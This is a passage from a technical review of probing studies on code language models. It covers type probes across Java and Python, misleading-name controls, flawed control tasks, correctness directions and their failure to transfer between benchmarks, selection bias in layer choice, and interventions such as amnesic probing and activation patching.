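Two of the three parts give the types explicitly. The Java example contains the lines `int n = 666;` and `int y = f_□(n);`, which declare the types of the argument and the result, and annotated Python does the same in its own notation. A probe for the result type could therefore pick up the type name near the gap. Gorgone and Carcassi present this task as a simple inference from a function's signature and its argument, but only unannotated Python requires that inference.

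### Transfer between Java and Python

The table gives selectivity for the two type tasks. Control accuracy stayed near chance, so adding 12.5 to each value gives the approximate task accuracy. "Python+" stands for annotated Python and "Python−" for unannotated.

| Model | Probe trained on | Argument: Java | Python+ | Python− | Result: Java | Python+ | Python− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Java | 87 | 77 | 73 | 91 | 45 | 4 |
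| CodeLlama | Python+ | 61 | 86 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 20 |
| CodeLlama | Python− | 47 | 83 | 84 | 45 | 74 | 44 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 | 68 | 64 | 83 | 70 | 15 |
| SantaCoder | Python+ | 48 | 86 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 17 |
| SantaCoder | Python− | 73 | 86 | 85 | 53 | 54 | 40 |

The best evidence for a shared representation is SantaCoder's score of 73 (about 85% accuracy) for argument types, from a probe trained on unannotated Python and tested on Java. The probe never saw an annotation in training, so it cannot have learned that the word `String` means text, and Gorgone and Carcassi rightly single out this direction as informative. But the two languages share some symbols that reveal a value's type, such as quotation marks and decimal points. An untrained network might pass enough information about these symbols to the marker to produce some transfer, and the study has no untrained baseline.

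Result types transfer far less evenly. CodeLlama's probe for unannotated Python reaches a selectivity of 45 on Java, while its Java probe reaches only 4 on unannotated Python, barely better than guessing. The model's representations of unannotated Python do contain the information, since a probe trained on them reaches 44. Probes trained on *annotated* Python also score only 20 and 17 on unannotated Python, so the change of language isn't the main obstacle. A layer mismatch may contribute for CodeLlama, whose Java probe uses layer 14 while its unannotated Python probe uses layer 18. But SantaCoder's result-type probes all use layer 12, and its Java probe still reaches only 15 on unannotated Python, compared with 40 for a probe trained on that code.

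The most likely explanation is that probes trained on annotated code mostly learn to read the annotation. If both languages encoded result types in the same way, a probe trained on one should work on the other about as well as a probe trained on that language. The asymmetry supports a weaker claim, that annotated code contains some of the signal that a probe finds in unannotated code, plus a stronger signal that unannotated code lacks. Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that their findings point to a "cross-lingual type manifold", but the results support this better for argument types than for result types.

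Some failures of transfer may have a simpler cause. CodeLlama's probes predicted `int` too often in the other language. Suppose the hidden states for Java are arranged exactly like those for Python but all shifted by the same vector v. The score for type k then becomes

s_k = w_k · (h + v) + b_k = (w_k · h + b_k) + w_k · v.

The last term is the same for every program, so it biases the probe towards the same types each time, even though the languages represent types identically apart from the shift. Subtracting each language's average hidden state before applying the probe would remove this bias. Gorgone and Carcassi did not normalise the hidden states, so their transfer scores may understate what the languages share.

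Even within unannotated Python, the probes may not have found the result of applying the right function. Each program offers two functions. Suppose a hidden state contains both return types but not which function fits, and suppose the two return types are independent and evenly spread. They agree in one program out of eight, and a guess between them is right in half of the others:

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56.25%.

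Subtracting 12.5 gives a selectivity of 44, which is CodeLlama's score; SantaCoder's is 40. In the example program both functions return `int`, so the probe would not have to choose. The result-type scores therefore give little evidence that the models identified which function applies. The function task also gives little evidence of this, since the probes' selectivities on unannotated Python were 12 and 4, or about 62% and 54% correct in a choice between two.

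Probe scores can also differ between languages when the probe is trained on all of them. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probed five language models for the role a variable plays, such as "stepper" for one that moves through a predictable sequence. They trained on several languages together and measured how often the probe ranks a true case above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. For steppers this was 0.972 in Python but 0.682 in JavaScript. A low score on a new language should therefore be compared with the score of a probe trained on that language, as the table above allows.

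### Names that contradict their types

For the renaming test, Gorgone and Carcassi gave every variable a name containing a wrong type and every function a name containing a wrong return type. The example program might become:

```
def f_bool(var_float):
    return var_float + 1

def f_str(var_int):
    return len(var_int)

var_str = 30328
var_bool = f_□(var_str)
```

Renaming the variables does not change what the program does. The table shows selectivity with the original names and then with the contradictory ones, for probes trained and tested on the same part of the dataset.

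| Model | Programs | Argument type | Result type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Java | 87 → 74 | 91 → 80 |
| CodeLlama | Annotated Python | 86 → 64 | 83 → 69 |
| CodeLlama | Unannotated Python | 84 → 61 | 44 → 32 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 → 71 | 83 → 72 |
| SantaCoder | Annotated Python | 86 → 70 | 79 → 68 |
| SantaCoder | Unannotated Python | 85 → 76 | 40 → 32 |

Most of the type signal remains after variables are renamed, but misleading names interfere even in Java, where the correct type is written right beside the name. Combining renaming with transfer to a second language lowers scores further. The score of CodeLlama's Java probe for argument types falls from 77 to 36 on annotated Python, the largest drop in the study.

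*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) set a precedent in English by replacing words in test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical form, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". "The dogs chased a ball" might become "the plonks stribbed a vask", with the same syntax tree. Two kinds of probe trained on ordinary sentences did worse on the nonsense ones for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first was a simple parser, whose share of correct tree edges fell by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT stayed 20.4 points above the baseline. The second was Hewitt and Manning's distance probe, scored by rank correlation. On BERT, its lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and on GPT-2 its score fell below that of a baseline that joins each word to the next.

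Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about what BERT knows, because the probe may be at fault. A probe trained on ordinary English can learn that dogs tend to chase things, and this cue disappears in nonsense. They recommend training the probe on nonsense as well. TypeProbe comes close to this because the names in its ordinary programs are random. Training on these programs gives the probe no evidence that names predict types, so any influence of a name on its answer probably comes from the model's hidden states. This argument is strongest for unannotated Python. In the other two parts, the probe may have learned to use type words in annotations, and `var_str` contains a type word.

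The errors suggest that misleading names mostly make the types harder for the probe to tell apart, rather than leading it to predict the type in the name. Gorgone and Carcassi drew each misleading name evenly from the seven wrong types, so a probe that followed the names would spread its errors evenly. Instead, SantaCoder's probe increasingly mistook `int` for `float`, CodeLlama's mistook `float` for `int`, and both confused lists with other lists, while text remained fairly easy to identify. Counting how often a wrong answer matches the type in the argument's name would settle this. If the name had no influence, about one wrong answer in seven should match.

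TypeProbe also lacks a version with neutral names such as `var_1`, so part of the drop may come from names that are just longer or stranger. When Vasson and colleagues gave the variable in question a neutral name, their probe's ranking score fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points out of 100, to between 87.8 and 88.7. A classifier given only the name fell from 60.2 to 49.2, which confirms that the renaming removed the cue. The probe's yes-or-no answers were less stable, changing for more than a tenth of the variables. These results concern roles in real code, so they cannot be subtracted from TypeProbe's drops, but they suggest that a misleading new name matters more than the loss of the old one.

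Even if renaming variables disrupts a probe, the model may still answer correctly. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, asked three language models, including GPT-4o mini, to infer the types of 317 Python variables from surrounding code that determines those types. They renamed only the variable in question, either to a placeholder or to a name that suggests a conflicting type. Compared with the original names, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant. By contrast, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, found that renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made StarCoderBase predict `Repository` instead of `dict`. However, they edited each program until the model failed, so their cases show that names can mislead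 a model without showing how often this happens.

### A control that always comes out at chance

Gorgone and Carcassi report selectivity, but their control task differs from the one Hewitt and Liang designed. They drew a new random label for every token rather than fixing one per word type. Because the probe reads one token per program, every program in effect got its own random label.

Like the shuffled labels in *Refit the Probe*, these labels can't measure how much a probe can memorise. Any probe trained on them would score about 12.5% on the type tasks when tested on new programs, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. CodeLlama's reported selectivity of 91 for result types in Java exceeds the maximum of 87.5 that Gorgone and Carcassi state, so either the control probe scored about 9% there, below chance, or the figure is wrong.

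Copying Hewitt and Liang's control exactly would not have worked, though, because the probe always reads the same token, the marker, and a label fixed by that token would be identical in every program. The label would have to depend on something else, such as the argument's name. Gorgone and Carcassi argue that their version is a reasonable approximation because names and values are random, and they are right about names. When nearly every name is new, the lookup table described by Pimentel and colleagues can do no better than always predicting the most common label, which is correct 12.5% of the time for eight equally common types. Even if a name recurs, memorising it would not help with the real task, because its type changes from program to program.

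The rest of the program is not randomised, so `len`, `String`, `+ 1` and square brackets can recur in thousands of programs with the same meaning. SantaCoder's type probe has 16,392 parameters and was trained on about 60,000 programs, so it has little capacity to memorise individual programs, but it could easily memorise a few dozen keywords or function bodies. A better control would give each pair of function bodies a random label and keep that label in every program that uses the pair. Researchers could also train the probe on some function bodies and test it on others.

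The transfer test partly makes up for this. A probe that had only memorised `String` would have nothing to match in unannotated Python, so the transfer of argument types is better evidence against keyword memorisation than any selectivity result in the study. The test does not rule out cues that both languages share.

### A marker split into four tokens

CodeLlama's first scores were too low because of a tokenisation error unrelated to types. After reviewers of the paper raised tokenisation as a possible confounder, Gorgone and Carcassi discovered that the gap-filling marker had been split into four tokens instead of being encoded as the single special token used in CodeLlama's training. The model had probably processed the marker as ordinary text rather than as a signal to fill the gap. Correcting the error raised CodeLlama's probing accuracy, and the published scores come from the corrected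 runs.

An error like this makes a property look less decodable than it is. It can also distort comparisons between models, since this one affected only CodeLlama and could have made the smaller SantaCoder look better at representing types. None of the usual controls would catch it, because random labels still give chance accuracy and a probe trained on the wrong hidden state can still reach a respectable score. Researchers can catch it by printing the tokens of a few prompts, confirming that the marker is a single token, and checking whether the model fills the gap with a plausible function name.

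Vasson and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which token it reads. They edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then tested whether the probe ranked the original above the edited version. At the variable's own position, the probes were right 50 to 59% of the time, which is close to guessing, but they were right 86 to 92% of the time at a mention of the variable inserted after the statement. In `best = max(best, x)`, a left-to-right model reaches the first `best` before the expression that determines its role.

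### Keywords that are easy to tell apart at every layer

A very high score can be as hard to interpret as one lowered by an error. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to distinguish words used as Python keywords from the same words used in other ways. For 24 constructs, including `for`, `import` and `break`, accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at all 28 layers. Wilam concludes that the distinction can be decoded from the earliest layers.

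The presence of the keyword cannot explain these scores, because both classes contain it. Other differences might. The method comes from an earlier study of a small Python model, by Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, which gives five examples of prompts that contain `break` but no break statement:

```
msg = "for break results"
x = 42  # break
breakdown_count = 5
{"break": True}
print("break time")
```

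A real `break` must be inside a loop, so the prompts that contain one also contain `for` or `while`, a colon and usually an indented line. A bag-of-words classifier could use these differences. The probe also reads only the last token, and the prompts above end in a quotation mark, a digit, a brace, a bracket or the keyword itself. If prompts with real statements tend to end in different tokens, the identity of the last token is enough to predict the label in many cases.

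Class proportions also matter. *CSP-Atlas* has 50 contrasting prompts for each construct, but about 1,480 prompts with real constructs for each of its 43 types of syntax node (63,800 in total). If the later probes used similar proportions, always answering "real" would be right about 97% of the time, so an accuracy of 97.6% means little without that baseline.

High accuracy in the earliest layers thus shows that the two sets of prompts are easy to separate before the model has done much processing, but it is weak evidence that the model has recognised a syntactic construct. In TypeProbe, scores peaked in the middle layers or somewhat later, as expected if the model has to work out the types. Wilam also measured which neurons respond to a construct but not to its bare keyword, and for Python in Qwen the share of these neurons peaked around layer 19. He attributes the contrast with the flat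 probe scores to signals too weak for the neuron measure to register, but surface cues would produce the same contrast.

Closely matched prompts could separate the two explanations. Both of these programs are valid Python, and only the first contains a break statement:

```
for x in items:          for x in items:
    break                    "break"
done = 1                 done = 1
```

The two programs have the same loop, indentation and last token. Their quotation marks still differ, but adding a string to the first program and an unquoted word to the second would balance them. If accuracy then started near chance and rose in later layers, the rise would show where the model begins to treat `break` as a statement.

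## The code-correctness signal: extraction settings and transfer

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of code correctness in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a program as correct if it passed its tests. Three of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder, specialise in code, and the fourth, Mistral, is a general language model.

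For each task, they combined the benchmark's reference solution with three failed attempts by other language models. They scored each of the four programs by its position along a single direction in the model's hidden states and selected the one with the highest score. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained Python problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call libraries such as numpy. The table shows the percentage of BigCodeBench tasks on which each method selected the correct program. Guessing is right about 25% of the time.

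| Method of selection | Mistral | Qwen | CodeLlama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of the program's tokens | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Stated confidence, better of two versions | 28.9 | 41.1 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Direction in hidden states | 51.1 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 56.3 |

The researchers measured stated confidence by asking the model to rate the code's correctness on a seven-step scale or to answer true or false. The direction beat stated confidence by 13 to 29 points on BigCodeBench and by at least 8.7 points on HumanEval.

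The likelihood scores suggest another explanation for this success. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 5% means the models nearly always gave some failed attempt a higher likelihood than the reference solution. Language models tend to assign high likelihood to code written by other language models, and here language models wrote all the wrong programs. A direction that tracked the style of reference solutions, or whether the model had seen them in training, could therefore also score well.

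A second experiment removes this cue by having each model rank ten of its own attempts. On BigCodeBench, the program that the direction ranked first passed the tests less often than a randomly chosen one for all four models (4.9% against 5.7% for Qwen, for example). The gaps are only three to eight tasks out of 367, because few attempts were correct on these tasks, which Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all failed. On HumanEval, choosing by the direction instead of at random raised Qwen's success rate from 64.5% to 85.1% but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%. The direction clearly separates reference solutions from other models' failed attempts, but the evidence that it tracks correctness itself is mixed.

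### Two ways to find a direction

Researchers commonly extract a direction from pairs of correct and incorrect programs in one of two ways. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, the first reflecting the program's correctness and the second its length.

| Pair | Correct program | Incorrect program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| B | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |
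| C | (2, 6) | (0, 5) | (2, 1) |
| D | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, −1) |

The mean-difference method subtracts the average incorrect program from the average correct one:

v = (3.5, 3.5) − (1.5, 3.5) = (2, 0).

The differences in length cancel out, so this direction depends only on correctness. To score a new program with hidden state h, the researcher projects h onto v by computing h · v / ‖v‖, which here gives the first number.

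Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the line along which the differences vary most. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues first subtract the average difference from each one. In the example this leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA finds length rather than correctness. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that avoids this by flipping the sign of each difference at random. If pairs C and D are flipped, the differences become (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). These vary more in the first number, so PCA finds correctness. The researcher still needs labelled examples to determine which end of the line means correct.

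Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues describe the subtraction but do not mention flips, so their PCA may have discarded part of the signal. PCA cannot have discarded all of it, because real pairs do not all differ by the same amount. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that when all pairs differ by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly, while other methods often do not.

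Both methods can still fail. If the lengths in the example differed by 3 instead of 1, PCA would find length even with the flips. If correct programs were always three units shorter, the mean difference would be (2, −3) and would reflect length more than correctness. Real pairs differ in many ways besides correctness. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The incorrect program loops over the odd positions and adds to a running total, while the reference solution computes the sum in one line. The difference between their hidden states may reflect the bug, the loop or the variable names.

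### No setting is best throughout

In an August 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much the result depends on choices like these. They tested every combination of the following options on the same four models.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method | PCA, mean difference |
| Hidden state | last token, average over the response |
| Prompt for fitting | neutral, concept, function |
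| Prompt for testing | neutral, concept |
| Source of the fitting pairs | the test benchmark itself, MBPP+, synthetic tasks |
| Test benchmark | HumanEval, BigCodeBench |
| Model | Mistral, Qwen, CodeLlama, OpenCoder |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations. The neutral prompt contains only the task and the program. The concept prompt asks the model to consider how correct the code is, and the function prompt tells it to write a correct or an incorrect implementation. Because the function prompt reveals the label, the researchers used it only for fitting. MBPP+ contains beginner-level Python problems, and a language model wrote the synthetic tasks.

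No configuration was best for every model and benchmark. Mean difference did better than PCA on average on both benchmarks, but the best option for every other setting depended on the benchmark or the model. On BigCodeBench, the best configuration for all four models was mean difference with neutral prompts and the average over the response. It selected the correct program 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 48 to 54% with the last token instead. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65 to 75% compared with 50 to 64% for the average. Results also varied more between models on HumanEval, where Qwen's best configuration reached 79.4% but gave only 45.5% for Mistral.

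Ribeiro and colleagues then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in accuracy among the choices and all their combinations, 63 terms in total. The pooled analysis covers both benchmarks but includes only directions fitted and tested on the same one. In this analysis, the benchmark alone explained less than 1% of the variation, but all terms involving it together explained about 47%. They conclude that the benchmark has little effect on the overall level of accuracy but determines which settings work.

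The 47% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The 63 terms add up to 100%, so none of the variation is attributed to chance. The 192 configurations allow 191 independent comparisons, and 96 of these involve the benchmark, so the benchmark terms would account for about half of the variation even if the results were pure noise. The individual terms are more convincing. The combination of benchmark and token position is only one comparison, but it explains 12% of the variation, compared with about 0.5% expected from noise. But the analysis cannot separate the effects of the test tasks and the fitting data, because the two change together.

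The 576 configurations do not cover every choice. The follow-up also ran the original study's configuration on BigCodeBench and got accuracies of 39.6 to 42.7%, compared with 50.3 to 56.3% in the original. The results probably differ because the original joined the parts of the prompt as plain text, whereas the follow-up generally built prompts in a structured way, for example with the model's chat template. Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the published accuracies in a separate check, so the earlier result is reproducible but depends on a detail that few readers would ask about.

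### What happens on another benchmark

Accuracy fell when the fitting pairs came from a different source. The table shows the average over all settings and models, as a percentage.

| Source of the fitting pairs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| MBPP+ | 35 | 43 |
| Synthetic tasks | 22 | 42 |

The best BigCodeBench setting lost even more accuracy than the average. With pairs from MBPP+, it selected the correct program 36.3% of the time for Mistral, 41.3% for CodeLlama and 41.1% for OpenCoder, down from more than 70% for each. With synthetic pairs, accuracy was 24.6% for Mistral, 16.3% for Qwen, 18.7% for CodeLlama and 28.4% for OpenCoder, so only OpenCoder stayed above chance.

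Other settings transferred better. With concept prompts for both fitting and testing, Mistral scored 64.6% using pairs from BigCodeBench and still scored 60.0% using pairs from MBPP+. But OpenCoder's score fell from 67.0% to 34.2% in the same setting. The target benchmark matters just as much. With mean difference, neutral prompts and the last token, Qwen's direction from MBPP+ scored 79.1% on HumanEval and 23.2% on BigCodeBench. HumanEval's short functions resemble those in MBPP+ more than BigCodeBench's library calls do, which probably explains much of the gap.

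Part of the loss may also come from the number of pairs used to fit each direction. In the original study's splits, on which the follow-up largely relies, each direction came from 46 pairs for BigCodeBench, 24 for MBPP+ and five for the synthetic tasks. Fitting on five pairs from every source would test how much this matters. The number of pairs cannot explain the whole loss, because HumanEval's own directions came from 15 pairs.

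Having too few pairs would not explain Qwen's 16.3% either. Guessing on 367 tasks would rarely score below 20%, so this direction does contain information about the candidates but ranks them the wrong way round, possibly because it partly measures how typical the code looks. A language model wrote both programs in each synthetic pair, and the correct one may look more typical. On BigCodeBench, the likelihood scores show that the failed attempts look more typical than the reference solution. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an earlier study of true and false statements in English, tested whether its directions followed truth or only separated probable text from improbable text, and the correctness studies need the same test.

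### Pairs that differ only in the bug

Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner signal from pairs without incidental differences. They made small changes to correct programs using 20 kinds of edit, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement, and kept the versions that failed the tests. An edit to the list problem above might look like this:

```
sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2)   # correct
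sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 != 0 and x % 2)   # incorrect
```

This produced 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. Directions extracted from such pairs by mean difference separated new pairs of the same kind with an average accuracy of 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. But their accuracy at selecting the correct program from the original four candidates was 19.6% on BigCodeBench and 47.6% on HumanEval, compared with 56.7% and 52.8% for directions fitted on the original pairs.

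These percentages are not directly comparable, because the new pairs appear to offer a choice between two programs and the benchmark test a choice among four. To pick the right program out of four, a direction must rank it above three wrong ones. If each comparison succeeded independently with probability 0.833, the direction would pick correctly in 0.833³ = 58% of cases. The score on pairs is therefore roughly equivalent to the 56.7%, but it is high enough that the drop to 19.6% is still a clear failure of transfer.

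Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the two tasks. Telling a program from a damaged copy of itself does not require judging an independent attempt that uses a different algorithm. This is convincing, but it does not explain why accuracy on BigCodeBench fell *below* chance, which might be due to how typical the code looks. A small random edit usually makes a program look less natural, so a direction fitted on these pairs may learn to favour natural-looking code, and on BigCodeBench the failed attempts look more natural. This bias would do less harm on HumanEval, where likelihood alone was right 21 to 37% of the time, and the loss there was small.

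They also added versions of the incorrect programs that a language model had rewritten without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables. The results hardly changed (19.0% and 48.5%), so they infer that the direction does not depend on such surface features. However, only the incorrect programs were rewritten. Rewriting the correct programs in the same way would be a better control, because both members of a pair would then have the same origin.

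### Choosing layers and settings after seeing the results

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on validation data, but they also report the accuracy of whichever layer did best on the test data. The table compares the two layers' accuracies on BigCodeBench, averaged over the mean-difference settings and the four models.

| Source of the fitting pairs | Layer chosen on validation data | Best layer on test data |
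|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| MBPP+ | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| Synthetic tasks | 21.5 | 40.5 |
| BigCodeBench, pairs differing only in the bug | 19.6 | 36.8 |

Reporting only the best layer would turn a result below chance (21.5%) into one well above it (40.5%). Some of this gain is luck, since the best of 32 layers guessing independently on 367 tasks would score about 30%. The rest suggests that some layers contain a signal that transfers, but finding them requires labelled examples from the new benchmark. For the pairs that differ only in the bug, choosing the layer on held-out BigCodeBench tasks raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%.

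Validation data protects against selection bias only in the choices made with it. The follow-up used it to choose the layer, but not the method, prompts or token position. The best BigCodeBench setting, at 71 to 77%, was the best of 24 on the *test* data. Luck probably contributed little to that result, since the same setting won for all four models. The top scores on HumanEval are more likely to be inflated, because the best setting differed between models and accuracy often varied by about ten points between folds. Ribeiro and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the accuracy of the whole sweep.

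Nested cross-validation, which chooses all settings within the training data, is a stricter remedy. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it for a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study split 444 programming tasks into training and test sets 50 times. For each split, it chose the layer and regularisation strength by cross-validation within the training set and used the test set only once. The most frequently chosen layer was selected in only 16 of the 50 splits, so the results would not have supported a claim that correctness is represented specifically in that layer.

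The probe predicts from the prompt alone whether the code the model is about to write will pass its tests. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, was 0.881, where 0.5 is guessing. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco predicted each number in the hidden state from prompt length and subtracted the prediction, which lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.842. The same technique could remove likelihood from the hidden states in the studies by Ribeiro and colleagues.

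But this probe makes its prediction before any code exists, so it must largely be estimating how difficult the task is for the model. Length is only one sign of difficulty, and a classifier trained on the prompt's words would be a stronger baseline. The four-candidate test by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues does not have this problem because all the candidates belong to the same task.

The more settings researchers try, the more they need fresh data for the final test. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses probes to predict whether generated code will be functional and secure. It tries 40 probe configurations per model and fits a separate probe for each programming language and type of security weakness. That splits the data into many small datasets, so some configurations will look good by chance.

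### Coding agents and closed models

Ribeiro and colleagues chose models of similar size to keep size from affecting the comparison, so their results don't show what happens in larger models. Each model also arranges its hidden states differently, so testing a finding on another model requires fitting a new direction.

Silva and colleagues extended correctness probing to coding agents, which edit a repository over many steps. They probed two newer models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, two benchmarks of real software tasks. The probes predicted whether the current code passes its tests with an AUC of about 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. When they tested a probe on the benchmark it was not trained on, the AUC at the best layer was 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna. These probes transferred much better than the directions did on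 BigCodeBench, but the comparison is loose because the models, tasks and measures all differ.

Task difficulty may also explain part of this success. The AUC compares cases from different tasks, so a probe can do well by recognising easy tasks, and signs of difficulty could carry over between two similar benchmarks. On SWE-Bench-Pro, Laguna's AUC for future edits fell to about 0.65 at 25 steps ahead but was still about 0.60 at 50, which is consistent with the probe relying partly on something that stays the same throughout a task. Silva and colleagues could test this by comparing only repeated attempts at the same task. The agent also reads the output of the tests it runs, so a classifier trained on that text would show how much the hidden states add.

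On SWE-Bench-Pro, a surface cue probably produced most of the score of Silva and colleagues' probe for whether code compiles or parses. The probe's AUC for Laguna was 0.760 after the first layer and at most 0.779 in any layer tested. The corresponding values for Qwen were 0.727 and 0.737, so later layers added almost nothing for either model. The programming language is an obvious candidate for the cue, because SWE-Bench-Pro contains several languages and code may fail to compile more often in some than in others. On SWE-Bench-Verified, which consists of Python projects, the AUC after the first layer was about 0.50, and probes trained on one benchmark scored close to chance on the other. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of code that fails to parse in SWE-Bench-Verified. Calculating the AUC separately for each language would help decide between the two explanations.

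For correctness, by contrast, Qwen's AUC on SWE-Bench-Pro rose from 0.664 after the first layer to 0.832 in a later one, so a cue already available after the first layer cannot explain the whole score.

Silva and colleagues expect to find similar representations in frontier models but acknowledge that nobody has shown this. Outsiders cannot check most of these models because probing requires hidden states, and companies that keep weights private usually return only text and sometimes token probabilities. The developers could run the probes, but others could not repeat the analysis. Outsiders can pass code written by a closed model through an open one, as Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues did with failed attempts by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, this produces the open model's hidden states, which cannot be used to determine how the closed model represented the code when it wrote it.

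## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a correctness signal transferred perfectly between benchmarks, it might not affect the code the model writes. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes.

### Information that the task cannot need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can decode information that the model does not use for its task. The model had to decide whether the second sentence in an English pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help the model choose an answer. Two further versions contained only singular subjects or only singular objects.

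They trained networks on each version and on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then probed all the networks for the property. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, random word vectors | Property held constant, random word vectors |
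|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless for the task hardly changed how well a probe could decode it. Probe accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the networks started with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors. But even with random vectors, the probes did equally well whether or not the property varied in training.

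Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network must determine whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states solved the task equally well but retained less information about the c, so a large model may have more room for information the task doesn't require.

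A code model learns to predict every token in its training data, so almost any property of a program is useful for some prediction. Researchers therefore have to ask whether the model uses a property to produce a particular output. For example, a variable's type could determine which method name the model writes after a dot without affecting where it closes a bracket.

### Removing, copying and adding

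Jin and Rinard's alternative semantics changed the probe's labels but not the hidden states, so it could not test whether the model uses what the probe reads. Three kinds of experiment do change the hidden states.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and measure the damage. If a linear probe detects a property along the direction w, subtracting

(w · h / ‖w‖²) w

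from the hidden state h removes everything the probe can detect. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), whose product with w is 0. One direction is rarely enough, so the method repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions it uses from all hidden states.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
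4. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

Removing any information might hurt the model, so "Amnesic Probing" also removes random directions, equal in number to those removed for the property being tested. Its main experiment alters the last layer of BERT and measures how often the model still predicts the right word when that word is visible in the input.

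| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words correct before (%) | After random removal (%) | After removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

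Removing part-of-speech information damaged word prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the last step of prediction depends on it. Phrase starts were also easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt prediction. Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 7.1%, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems, because removing any 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything. When BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy was 4.7% after both the random and the targeted removals. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count grammatical relations among the important properties. They also report no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong one.

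AST-Probe would suit this test well. One could remove its 128 syntactic directions while a model writes code and check whether this causes more syntax errors than removing 128 random directions.

A second method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Take TypeProbe's example, in which `f_a` adds 1 to its argument and `f_b` returns its length:

```
n = 30328              n = "abc"
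y = f_□(n)             y = f_□(n)
```

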